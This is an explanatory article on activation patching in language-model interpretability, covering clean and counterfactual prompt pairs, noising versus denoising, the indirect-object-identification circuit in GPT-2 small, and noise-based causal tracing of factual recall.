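# Clean and corrupted runs: the paired inputs of activation patching

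## What the clean, corrupted and patched runs are

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network cause a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves some of the values it computes along the way, then runs it on a different input while overwriting selected values with the saved ones. If overwriting those values changes the output, they influence it. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers mostly apply it to language models, and the results depend heavily on how the two inputs differ.

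### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the language models in this research are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and after each layer the model has one vector, called a hidden state, for every token position. Any value the model computes internally is called an activation.

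Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position to another, so a head working at the word "in" can fetch something the model computed earlier at "Tower". MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the information at a single position. Both kinds add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) writes the hidden state after a layer as the previous hidden state plus an attention term plus an MLP term. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often use for this work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

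The model converts the final hidden state at the last position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities.

### Three runs on two prompts

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with a pair of landmarks.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
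2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome". The researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but at one chosen component the researcher swaps in the value from the Eiffel Tower run. Everything downstream computes as usual.

If the patched run's output moves towards "Paris", the chosen component was carrying information about which landmark the prompt named. The output usually falls between the two answers. The researcher then repeats the patched run for every component of interest and plots the effects. For the attention heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 144 patched runs.

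"Corrupted" is a slightly misleading word here. Nothing is wrong with the sentence about the Colosseum, which is ordinary text with its own correct answer. A corrupted prompt of this sort is a counterfactual prompt, and together with a clean prompt that differs from it only in the detail under study it makes a minimal pair. (Meng and colleagues corrupted their prompts with random noise instead.)

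Activation patching uses a second prompt to isolate which information a component handles. Ablation, a simpler test, sets the component's output to zero and checks whether the answer gets worse, but a prompt carries many pieces of information at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists some of them for "The Colosseum is in": the sentence is English, it states a fact about a location, and the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component that handles any of these hurts the answer, so the damage doesn't show which one it handles.

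The researcher chooses which property to test by choosing how the two prompts differ. Patching from "The Louvre is in" tests for the landmark, while patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" keeps the landmark and changes the language. Ending the Colosseum prompt with "the city of" in one run and "the country of" in the other keeps both the landmark and the language but changes which fact completes the prompt. A component that processes only what the prompts share should have nearly the same activation in both runs, so copying that activation across does almost nothing. This makes the method precise, but it also means that patching can never reveal a component whose job is the same for both prompts, however important it is to the model's output. Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching tends to push the model less far out of distribution than ablation does, because the inserted values come from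 real text.

### Measuring how far the output moved

Researchers mostly use three measures. The simplest is the probability of the clean answer, here "Paris". The logit difference is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole output distributions. If p(t) is the probability of token t in the clean run and q(t) is its probability in another run, the divergence is the sum of p(t) × log(p(t)/q(t)) over all tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

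To compare patches across prompts, researchers commonly rescale the result:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes the same ratio from probabilities and reports it as a percentage.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −3.0 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. These numbers are invented. The score is (1.5 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.75. Now suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the model gives no probability to anything except "Paris" and "Rome". The other two measures then follow from the same three runs:

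| Measure (invented example) | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.0 | −3.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.818 | 0.85 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 2.715 | 0.082 | 0.97 |

One patch restores three quarters of the behaviour or nearly all of it, depending on the measure. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Transformer components add to the hidden state, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit. The effect on the probability depends on its starting value. They estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of any component that raises the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" equally, for example by promoting city names in general.

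The logit difference also has a weakness. In the invented example, a patch that only broke the model, so that it gave both cities the same logit, would produce a logit difference of 0 and a score of 0.5, which looks like partial success. Checking the two logits separately guards against this mistake.

Probability has a different weakness, which is that it can miss components that push against the right answer. The corrupted run above gives "Paris" a probability of 0.047, so no patch can lower it by more than that, while the logit difference has no lower limit. Zhang and Nanda saw this problem in GPT-2 small, where the corrupted runs gave the right answer an average probability of 0.03. Of two heads known to hurt performance, they found only one when they measured probability, but both when they measured logit difference.

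Scores can fall below 0 or above 1. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets such scores as a sign that the patched site interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation, since a patch can overshoot the clean behaviour or move the output away from it. The clean and corrupted outputs must also be far enough apart, or small changes in the output will produce large scores.

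### Denoising and noising

The procedure described so far, called denoising, copies clean activations into the corrupted run to find which ones restore the behaviour. Noising instead copies corrupted activations into the clean run to find which ones break the behaviour. The two methods don't necessarily identify the same components.

Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a toy circuit of three components, in which A and B feed into C and only C reaches the output. If 1 stands for a component's clean value and 0 for its corrupted value, all three components are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

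If C is an AND gate, it is 1 only when A and B are both 1. Denoising starts with all three at 0. Patching only A to 1 leaves C at 0 because B is still 0, and patching only B fails for the same reason, so only patching C itself restores the output. Noising starts with all three at 1, and setting any one of them to 0 breaks the output.

With an OR gate, C is 1 when at least one of A and B is 1. Denoising any one of A, B or C makes C equal to 1 and restores the behaviour. Under noising, setting A to 0 leaves B at 1, so C doesn't change. Setting only B to 0 doesn't change C either, so only noising C directly has an effect.

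| Gate | Components that denoising finds | Components that noising finds |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C | A, B, C |
| C = A OR B | A, B, C | C |

Heimersheim and Nanda summarise denoising as testing whether activations are "sufficient to restore" the behaviour, and noising as testing whether they are "necessary to maintain" it, though both phrases have a narrower meaning here than their wording suggests.

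A component is sufficient to restore a behaviour if patching in its clean value brings the behaviour back when the rest of the run starts out corrupted. The component may still be unable to do the task alone, because the corrupted run supplies everything the two prompts share and the clean value already reflects earlier computation from the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer maps the combination to "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, denoising the neuron is enough, because its saved value already reflects both words. Denoising the head isn't enough, because the word at the "Peace" position is still wrong. Noising the neuron, the head or the word embeddings breaks the completion.

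A value is necessary to maintain a behaviour if corrupting that value alone, while the other inputs to the computation stay clean, breaks the behaviour. A component can fail this test and still contribute to the behaviour if something else performs the same function. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised model in which ablation removes a component's contribution from the weights. When several components each carry enough information to flip a decision, patching any one of them flips it, but removing any one may change nothing. Without further assumptions, neither the patching effect nor the removal effect bounds the other.

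There is some evidence that real models contain such gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used both noising and denoising to search GPT-2 small for the connections behind one grammatical task. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER, for inputs whose contributions sum, if both did. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component. As expected from the labels, removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, removing a single OR connection did little, and removing a second ADDER connection did clearly more damage than removing one. The OR connections also came almost entirely from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, ADDER connections get mislabelled as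 AND or OR, so Chen and colleagues kept the same number from each.

### Where the method came from, and its many names

Activation patching builds on two lines of work from 2020. In one, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) borrowed a technique from causal inference that separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. In the standard illustration, a drug affects patients' health directly, but it also gives them headaches, and the aspirin they take for these affects their health too. Vig and colleagues treated attention heads and neurons as the intermediate variables. In their worked example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. Changing "nurse" to "man" gives 31.5% and 2.4%. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the nurse prompt and set the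 neuron to its value from the man prompt. To measure the direct effect, they ran the man prompt and held the neuron at its value from the nurse prompt. They studied attention heads in the same way on different sentences, changing "she" to "he" or the reverse, and found that patching 10 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching all 144.

If the nurse prompt is the clean one, a noising run gives the indirect effect and a denoising run gives the direct effect. Vig and colleagues found that the two roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised them because the model is so nonlinear. The two add up to the total only when noising and denoising a component shift the output by the same amount. The direct and indirect effects of A would add up to double the total in the AND gate above, and to zero in the OR gate.

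In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) started instead from an algorithm and asked whether a model implemented it. They called the swap an "interchange intervention". They made about 7 million swaps at one location in BERT, an earlier language model, covering every pair of examples in their dataset of 2,678. The results matched the algorithm only on some subsets, the largest with 98 examples, which is why the title includes the word "partially".

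*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates such a test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that some location in the network holds the sum of the first two. If that is right, running the network on (1, 2, 3) with that location's value copied from a run on (4, 5, 6) should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which neither input would produce on its own.

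Researchers have never agreed on names for the two inputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) calls the input that supplies the value the "source" and the input whose run receives it the "base". *Parasite Features* (2026) uses the same terms. Heimersheim and Nanda write "source" and "destination". Other researchers pair "original" with "counterfactual", and in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) the counterfactual input supplies the value. None of these labels determines which run is clean, because the source is the clean prompt in denoising and the corrupted prompt in noising. *CAuSE* (2025) also reverses "base" and "source", putting the base value into the source run, so it helps to check which run a paper overwrites before reading its results.

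"Resample ablation" is another name for noising. Meng and colleagues used "causal tracing" for their noise-based method, in which the patched run is called the "corrupted-with-restoration run". Other writers later used the term for any copying of clean activations into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend dropping it, but it is still worth keeping for Meng and colleagues' method, since "denoising" already covers the broader meaning.

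## Choosing a counterfactual prompt

The corrupted prompt determines what patching can find, and the most studied example of this is a small grammatical task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small performs the task, which required several different corrupted prompts.

### The task and the heads behind it

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model should complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S), whose first and second appearances are labelled S1 and S2. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and call the resulting distribution p_IOI. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of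 the time. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, and the probability of the indirect object averaged 49%.

A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that do roughly this. The main classes are:

- Duplicate Token Heads work at S2. They attend to S1 and signal that the name has appeared before. Induction Heads produce a similar signal by a different route, with help from Previous Token Heads.
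- S-Inhibition Heads work at the last position. They attend to S2 and steer the next class of heads away from the repeated name.
- Name Mover Heads also work at the last position, where they attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. There are three of them: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.
- Negative Name Mover Heads (10.7 and 11.10) lower the logit of the name they attend to, which hurts performance.

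### Why Wang and colleagues used three new names

Wang and colleagues call the clean prompt x_orig and the corrupted prompt x_new. They made x_new by keeping the template and inserting three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They call the distribution of these prompts p_ABC. No name repeats, so the sentence has no single right answer, but the grammar is intact and a name should still come next. The two prompts therefore differ in everything the task depends on but are otherwise mostly the same.

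The pair served mainly for path patching, a kind of noising that changes what one component passes to another. In ordinary patching, a change to an early head spreads to everything after it, so a large effect doesn't show whether the head acts on the output directly or through a later head. Path patching separates these possibilities. To test whether a head directly affects some receiver, which can be an input to a later head or the final hidden state:

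1. Run the model on x_orig and on x_new, and save the activations from both.
2. Run it on x_orig with the chosen head set to its x_new value and every other head held at its x_orig value. Record the value that the receiver would take.
3. Run it on x_orig again with the receiver set to that recorded value, let everything after the receiver compute as usual, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, averaging over more than 200 pairs. When the final hidden state was the receiver, patching any of the three Name Mover Heads greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching either Negative Name Mover Head greatly increased it. They then made the Name Mover Heads' queries the receiver (the query is the part of a head's input that determines where it attends) and found four S-Inhibition Heads. They repeated the step to find the heads that feed those.

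Wang and colleagues also used p_ABC for ablation, replacing a head's activation with its average over many p_ABC sentences. An average preserves whatever all the sentences have in common. If a head outputs 1 when a name repeats and 0 when none does, its average over p_IOI is 1, because every sentence in p_IOI repeats a name, and the "ablated" head would still signal a repetition. Its average over p_ABC is 0, which removes the signal. They averaged within each template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. When they ablated all the attention heads outside the circuit this way, the model kept 87% of its logit difference.

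### Four ways to corrupt one sentence

Replacing the names with three new ones can show that a head matters for the task, but researchers need smaller changes to learn what information the head carries. The table compares four corruptions of the Mary and John sentence. For the results in the last column, Wang and colleagues copied the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs from each kind of corrupted prompt into the clean run. The numbers are averages over many sentences, and positive numbers mean that the model still preferred the clean prompt's right answer.

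| Names in the prompt | Repeated name | Its first position | Right answer | Logit difference after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: Mary and John … John | John | Second | Mary | 3.55 (no change) |
| (a) Mary and John … Mary | Mary | First | John | −3.16 |
| (b) John and Mary … Mary | Mary | Second | John | 1.77 |
| (c) John and Mary … John | John | First | Mary | −0.99 |
| (d) Alice and Bob … Carol | None | None | None | Not part of this experiment |

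Corruption (a) changes only one word and reverses the right answer, but it changes both which name repeats and where the repeated name first appeared. Patching with (a) will detect a component that carries either fact, but the result won't show which one.

Corruption (b) changes which name repeats but keeps its position, so a component that carries only the position has the same activation in both runs and stays hidden. Corruption (c) does the reverse. John is still the repeated name, but he now comes first, so patching can detect components that track position. (Both corruptions also exchange the names in the first two slots, so a component that simply stores the name at one of those slots will show up either way.)

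Corruptions (a), (b) and (c) all still repeat a name, so patching with them cannot detect a component that registers only that some name has repeated. Patching with (d) can, but (d) also changes everything else.

The results show that the S-Inhibition Heads carry both kinds of information, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal (which name) and the position signal (where it first appeared). The position signal has a larger effect on the logit difference, which is roughly 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T, where P is 1 if the position signal matches the clean prompt and −1 if it is reversed, and T is the same for the token signal. For (c), this gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, while the measured value was −0.99. The average error across the conditions they tested was 7% of the baseline.

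"Mary" is the right answer to both the clean prompt and corruption (c), but copying the S-Inhibition outputs from (c) into the clean run made the model rank "John" above "Mary". Those outputs steer attention away from the first name, which is right for (c) and wrong for the clean prompt. A rule that the two prompts must have different answers would have excluded this test. The raw logit difference works as a metric here, but the usual score from 0 to 1 doesn't, because the clean and corrupted runs have nearly the same logit difference and the score's denominator is close to zero.

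To find where the position signal came from, Wang and colleagues then patched the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. When they used prompts with altered positions, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-Inhibition Heads. When they used prompts with a different repeated name in the same position, it fell by less than 8% of that drop. So these earlier heads pass on where the repeated name was and almost nothing about which name it was. Patching with (a) alone would have made them look important without showing why.

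Researchers can also test the role of repetition without patching. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which repeated the indirect object, the model preferred the subject 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the model preferred the subject only 0.4% of the time.

### Which token to change

Zhang and Nanda searched for the same heads with ordinary denoising and compared two choices of token. In one version they changed S2 to the other name, which is corruption (a). In the other they left S2 alone and changed S1 and IO to random names. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With the logit difference as the measure, the two versions found the following:

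| Names changed | Corrupted prompt | Name Mover Heads found | S-Inhibition Heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | Mary and John … Mary | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| S1 and IO | Alice and Bob … John | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 |

The pattern hardly depended on the technique. Zhang and Nanda tried six combinations of two corruption methods (replacing names or adding random noise) and three measures. Changing S2 never revealed more than one Name Mover Head. Changing S1 and IO revealed all three in five of the six combinations, but only head 9.9 when names were replaced and the effect was measured by probability.

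Zhang and Nanda explain that each change traces different information. In "Alice and Bob … John", the name "Mary" is absent. Restoring an S-Inhibition Head can't bring it back, because that head can only redirect attention among the names that are present. Restoring a Name Mover Head can, because its saved output already contains the name. In "Mary and John … Mary", both names are available and the model only has to choose the right one, so the heads that steer the choice have large effects. Either experiment alone would have found only half of the circuit, and Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several tokens where the task allows it.

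### How the pair limits the measure

The corrupted prompt also determines how far a patch can lower the probability of the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names, this probability was already 0.0005 before patching, because the right name no longer appeared in the prompt. They could detect both Negative Name Mover Heads by logit difference, but neither by probability.

This limit especially affects denoising. Noising starts from the clean run, where the right name has a probability of about one half, so the probability can either rise or fall. A researcher who wants to use three new names and measure probability can avoid most of the problem by noising instead.

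A well-chosen pair can also make a measure more informative. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a model picks the larger of two numbers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean prompt contains 91 and 57, so the right answer is 91, and the corrupted prompt replaces 91 with 23, so the right answer becomes 57. When the researchers copied a clean hidden state into the corrupted run, the model answered with the equivalent of 23, the smaller number in the corrupted prompt. The hidden state evidently determined which of the two numbers later layers treated as the maximum, but didn't supply the number itself. The researchers therefore measured the effect of their patches by comparing the model's scores for 23 and 57. Unlike the score for 91, the score for 23 can't rise just because a patch carries the number over from the clean run, since 23 isn't in the clean prompt.

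### When a backup hides the effect

Even with a good pair of prompts, ablating heads can be misleading because other heads may compensate. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads together, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to copy the right name instead. Wang and colleagues named the eight with the largest effects Backup Name Mover Heads, although only four of them closely resemble the originals. The Negative Name Mover Heads also lowered the logit difference less than before, and head 10.7 even began to raise it.

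The Name Mover Heads and their backups form a real OR gate, since the right name reaches the output if either group copies it. Removing the Name Mover Heads therefore makes them look unimportant. Path patching found them anyway because it holds all the other heads at their clean values, which keeps the backups from switching on.

In the toy OR gate, both inputs are active in the clean run, and denoising either one restores the behaviour. The backup heads are harder to find because they do little in the clean run. Their saved activations contain little of the answer, so copying one into a corrupted run should restore little. Wang and colleagues found these heads only after ablating the Name Mover Heads and repeating the search.

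Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups exist because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but they didn't test this. Compensation is usually less complete than it was here. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate of about 70%, which leaves enough of the original component's effect for patching to detect.

### Checking a pair before using it

The two prompts should normally have the same number of tokens, because patching copies an activation from a position in one run to the matching position in the other. Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are one token long. This requirement can restrict what a study covers. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tested how models recover from prompts damaged by deleting, replacing or misspelling words, or by inserting irrelevant sentences. They left deletions and insertions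 out of their patching experiments because both change the token count, and they excluded any prompt with replaced or misspelled words whose token count differed from the original's.

The two prompts don't need to be the same length if the researcher is studying what happens while the model responds. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses prompts of different lengths, keeps the response the same in both runs, and matches activations by their position in the response.

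The model should also answer both prompts correctly. If it fails on the clean prompt, there is no correct behaviour to trace, and if it fails on the corrupted one, the difference between the runs includes whatever went wrong. Prompts like those in p_ABC have no right answer, so a researcher can only check that the model no longer favours the original name. Some studies also set a numerical threshold. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies character counting, keeps a pair only if the clean run's score is positive and exceeds the corrupted run's by more than 0.5. Both scores use the clean prompt's answer as the target. The threshold rules out the small denominators that make rescaled scores unreliable.

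How much the prompts should differ depends on the purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda advise narrow changes for exploring, because these show what each component tracks. Denoising also tends to find too few components and noising too many, and narrow changes reduce both problems. For confirming a finished circuit, they recommend wide changes that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles. The researcher then noises every component outside the circuit and checks that the behaviour survives. By this standard, (b) and (c) are good for exploring and (d) is good for confirming.

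### Fixing the counterfactual, or using more than one

If the corrupted prompt partly defines the task, then two methods tested on different corrupted prompts aren't being compared on the same task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, therefore assigns fixed counterfactuals to every prompt. In the paper's IOI example, a counterfactual that replaces a name with a random one changes the task from producing the right name to choosing it over a random name.

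*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on this benchmark for models that got at least 75% of a task right. The results include two versions of a fast approximation to patching, one using counterfactual prompts and the other using average activations. The counterfactual version found circuits that behaved more like the full model in all eleven combinations of task and model. For IOI in GPT-2 small, its circuit's distance from the full model was 0.03, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.29 for the version using averages.

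That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the benchmark also used counterfactuals to score the circuits, which favours methods that search with them. One test had a known answer, because it used a model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a particular IOI circuit. In that test, the version with averages identified the true connections slightly better, scoring 0.78 to the counterfactual version's 0.73.

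Fixing one counterfactual makes methods comparable, but understanding a mechanism often takes more than one. To answer a multiple-choice question, for example, a model has to choose an answer and work out which letter goes with it. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) built one kind of counterfactual that moved the letters and another that moved the answers' content. They copied the hidden state at the end of an option in the clean prompt to the option with the same letter in the corrupted prompt. The table gives the usual rescaled score, based on the logit of the clean answer.

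| Model | Letters moved | Content moved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.91 |

With only the first kind of counterfactual, the patch seems to work well in both models, and better in Llama. With the second kind, the patch mostly fails in Llama once the content around it changes, but works even better than before in Qwen. Wong and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how the two models store information about each option.

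## Corrupting with noise, and how the results differ

Building a good counterfactual prompt takes work, and some prompts have no close match. Meng and colleagues avoided this problem with causal tracing, which keeps the prompt's wording and adds random noise to the embeddings.

### How causal tracing works

Meng and colleagues wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They had the model complete factual sentences and selected 1,000 for which it named the right answer before any other capitalised word. They then ran the model on each prompt in three ways:

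1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researchers save every hidden state and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the model gets the same prompt, but the researchers add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here those of "The Space Needle". The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in ordinary text.
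3. In the patched run, the model starts from the noisy embeddings again, but the researchers reset one hidden state, at one token position and one layer, to its clean value.

They did this for every position and layer, using ten samples of noise for each prompt. Two differences in the probability of the right answer summarise the results:

total effect = clean − corrupted

indirect effect = patched − corrupted

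The total effect is the damage done by the noise, and the indirect effect is how much of that damage one restored state repairs. (In Vig and colleagues' study the indirect effect corresponded to noising, but here it comes from denoising.)

### Where the traces pointed

The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, and Meng and colleagues give the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points. Hidden states had large indirect effects in the last few layers at the end of the prompt and in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. The first is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. At the subject's last token, the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, so restoring a single vector recovered nearly half of the lost probability on average.

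Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring the output of one layer did almost nothing, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. The 6.6 isn't directly comparable with the 8.7 for hidden states, because a hidden state includes everything that earlier layers added at its position, while the MLP figure covers only the outputs of ten layers.

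They also restored hidden states at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, but states in higher layers mostly kept it. Doing the same with attention produced no such change. This suggests that the answer depends on how the middle MLP layers process the early representation of the subject.

Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add memorised facts about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. The pattern is an average, and some prompts don't fit it. In a prompt about the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", for example, the important token was "Mitsubishi".

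### Changing the noise

The results could depend on the choice of noise, so Meng and colleagues tried several alternatives. When they reduced the noise to one standard deviation, the total effect became so small that they could hardly measure what any state restored. Uniform noise worked, as did Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings, though both gave smaller effects. When they also added noise to the token after the subject, the effects shrank somewhat but still peaked at the last subject token, so the peak wasn't simply at the last noisy position.

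All of these checks replace one kind of noise with another. They show that the result doesn't depend on the exact noise distribution, but they can't show whether it would hold if the corrupted prompt were real text.

In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) report how the noise level affects results in a newer model. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, they restored one expert's contribution on 128 facts and measured the logit difference between the true answer and a false one. The last column of the table is the third column divided by the second.

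| Noise, in standard deviations | Average drop caused by the noise | Average gain from restoring the expert | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.259 | 0.098 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.909 | 0.406 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5.697 | 0.459 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.004 | 0.478 | 8.0% |

The gain is almost five times as large at the highest noise level as at the lowest, but the share hardly changes. Rescaling therefore removes most of the dependence on the noise level, at least for this expert. Lu and colleagues had already chosen the expert using noise at three standard deviations, so the test doesn't show whether weaker noise would have led them to a different one. Heimersheim and Nanda are more worried about the noise level, because a model can sometimes still give the right answer if the noise is even slightly weaker than in the original method.

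### Noise against a matched prompt

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for similar ones of equal token length. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", with each prompt serving once as the clean input and once as the corrupted one. They restored MLP outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL. When they restored windows of five layers, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

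Replacement agrees better with another part of the original claim, that the last subject token is special. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle ones:

| Measure | Replacement | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 4.33 | 1.74 |
| Logit difference | 1.22 | 0.77 |

The last token stands out more with replacement than with noise on either measure. With noise, when the measure is logit difference, the last token has less effect than the middle tokens.

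Zhang and Nanda also detected different attention heads with the two methods on the indirect object task. They corrupted the second mention of the subject, either by adding noise or by changing it to the other name. The table lists the heads they detected when they measured probability.

| Class of head | Replacement | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.9 | None |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7 | 10.7, 11.10 |
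| S-Inhibition | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.9, 8.6 |
| Induction | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Duplicate Token | None | 3.0, and 0.10 with the wrong sign |

One advantage of noise here is that it leaves the right name with an average probability of 0.13, much higher than under replacement, so the harm done by head 11.10 can be detected. With logit difference as the measure, the two methods give nearly the same results and differ only on head 3.0.

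The result for head 0.10 is harder to dismiss. This head normally helps the model by signalling that a name has appeared before, but restoring its clean activation in the noise-corrupted run made performance worse. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly, and Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention to the first mention of the name largely disappeared.

They suspected that noise was breaking the model's mechanisms as well as removing information, so they looked at the Name Mover Heads, which copy the right name to the output. In clean runs, these heads gave the right name an average attention of 0.58. Under replacement, the heads behaved the same way with the two names exchanged. Under noise, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other.

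The split alone isn't strong evidence of a broken mechanism, because a working head might also divide its attention between the two names if noise hides which one repeats. Zhang and Nanda found more convincing evidence by restoring the S-Inhibition Heads, whose output steers the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name. Under replacement, this brought the rescaled logit difference to 1.04, a full recovery. Under noise, the difference reached only 0.49, and the Name Mover Heads didn't return to their normal attention pattern. If noise had removed only the information that the S-Inhibition Heads supply, restoring them should have worked in both cases. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and suggest that noise also sends damaged information to the Name Mover Heads by other routes.

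They also got less tidy results from noise on two other tasks. In one, GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. When effects were measured by logit difference, each method found five helpful heads, three of which were the same, but noise also marked three heads as harmful. Four of the five heads that replacement found also appear in circuits other researchers had identified. In the other task, a small model fills in a missing argument name in Python documentation. Noise again gave scattered results, although both methods found the two heads that matter most.

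### Restoring several layers at once

Restoring layers in groups can also make a peak look higher. Zhang and Nanda tested this by corrupting with noise and measuring probability, as in the original study. They restored the MLP outputs of neighbouring layers together, then restored the same layers one at a time and added up the effects.

| Layers restored together | Peak compared with the sum of single-layer effects |
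|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 times |
| 5 | 1.75 times |
| 10 | 1.59 times |

Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons. Restoring several layers at once stops corrupted information from passing between them, and some layers may do together what none can do alone. Either way, the effect is real, but it comes from the whole group of layers, and the one at the centre may be no more important than the others. They therefore recommend trying single layers first.

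Noise and replacement were both tested with windows of the same size, so the windows don't explain the gap between them. But the windows do make the original evidence look stronger. When Zhang and Nanda patched single MLP layers, they saw at most a weak peak in the middle layers with either method.

### What noise is good for

Noise is practical because it needs only one prompt, so the researcher doesn't have to find a second subject that has the same token length and that the model also knows about. Zhang and Nanda prefer replacement wherever possible, but they accept noise when tokens don't align or no similar tokens exist.

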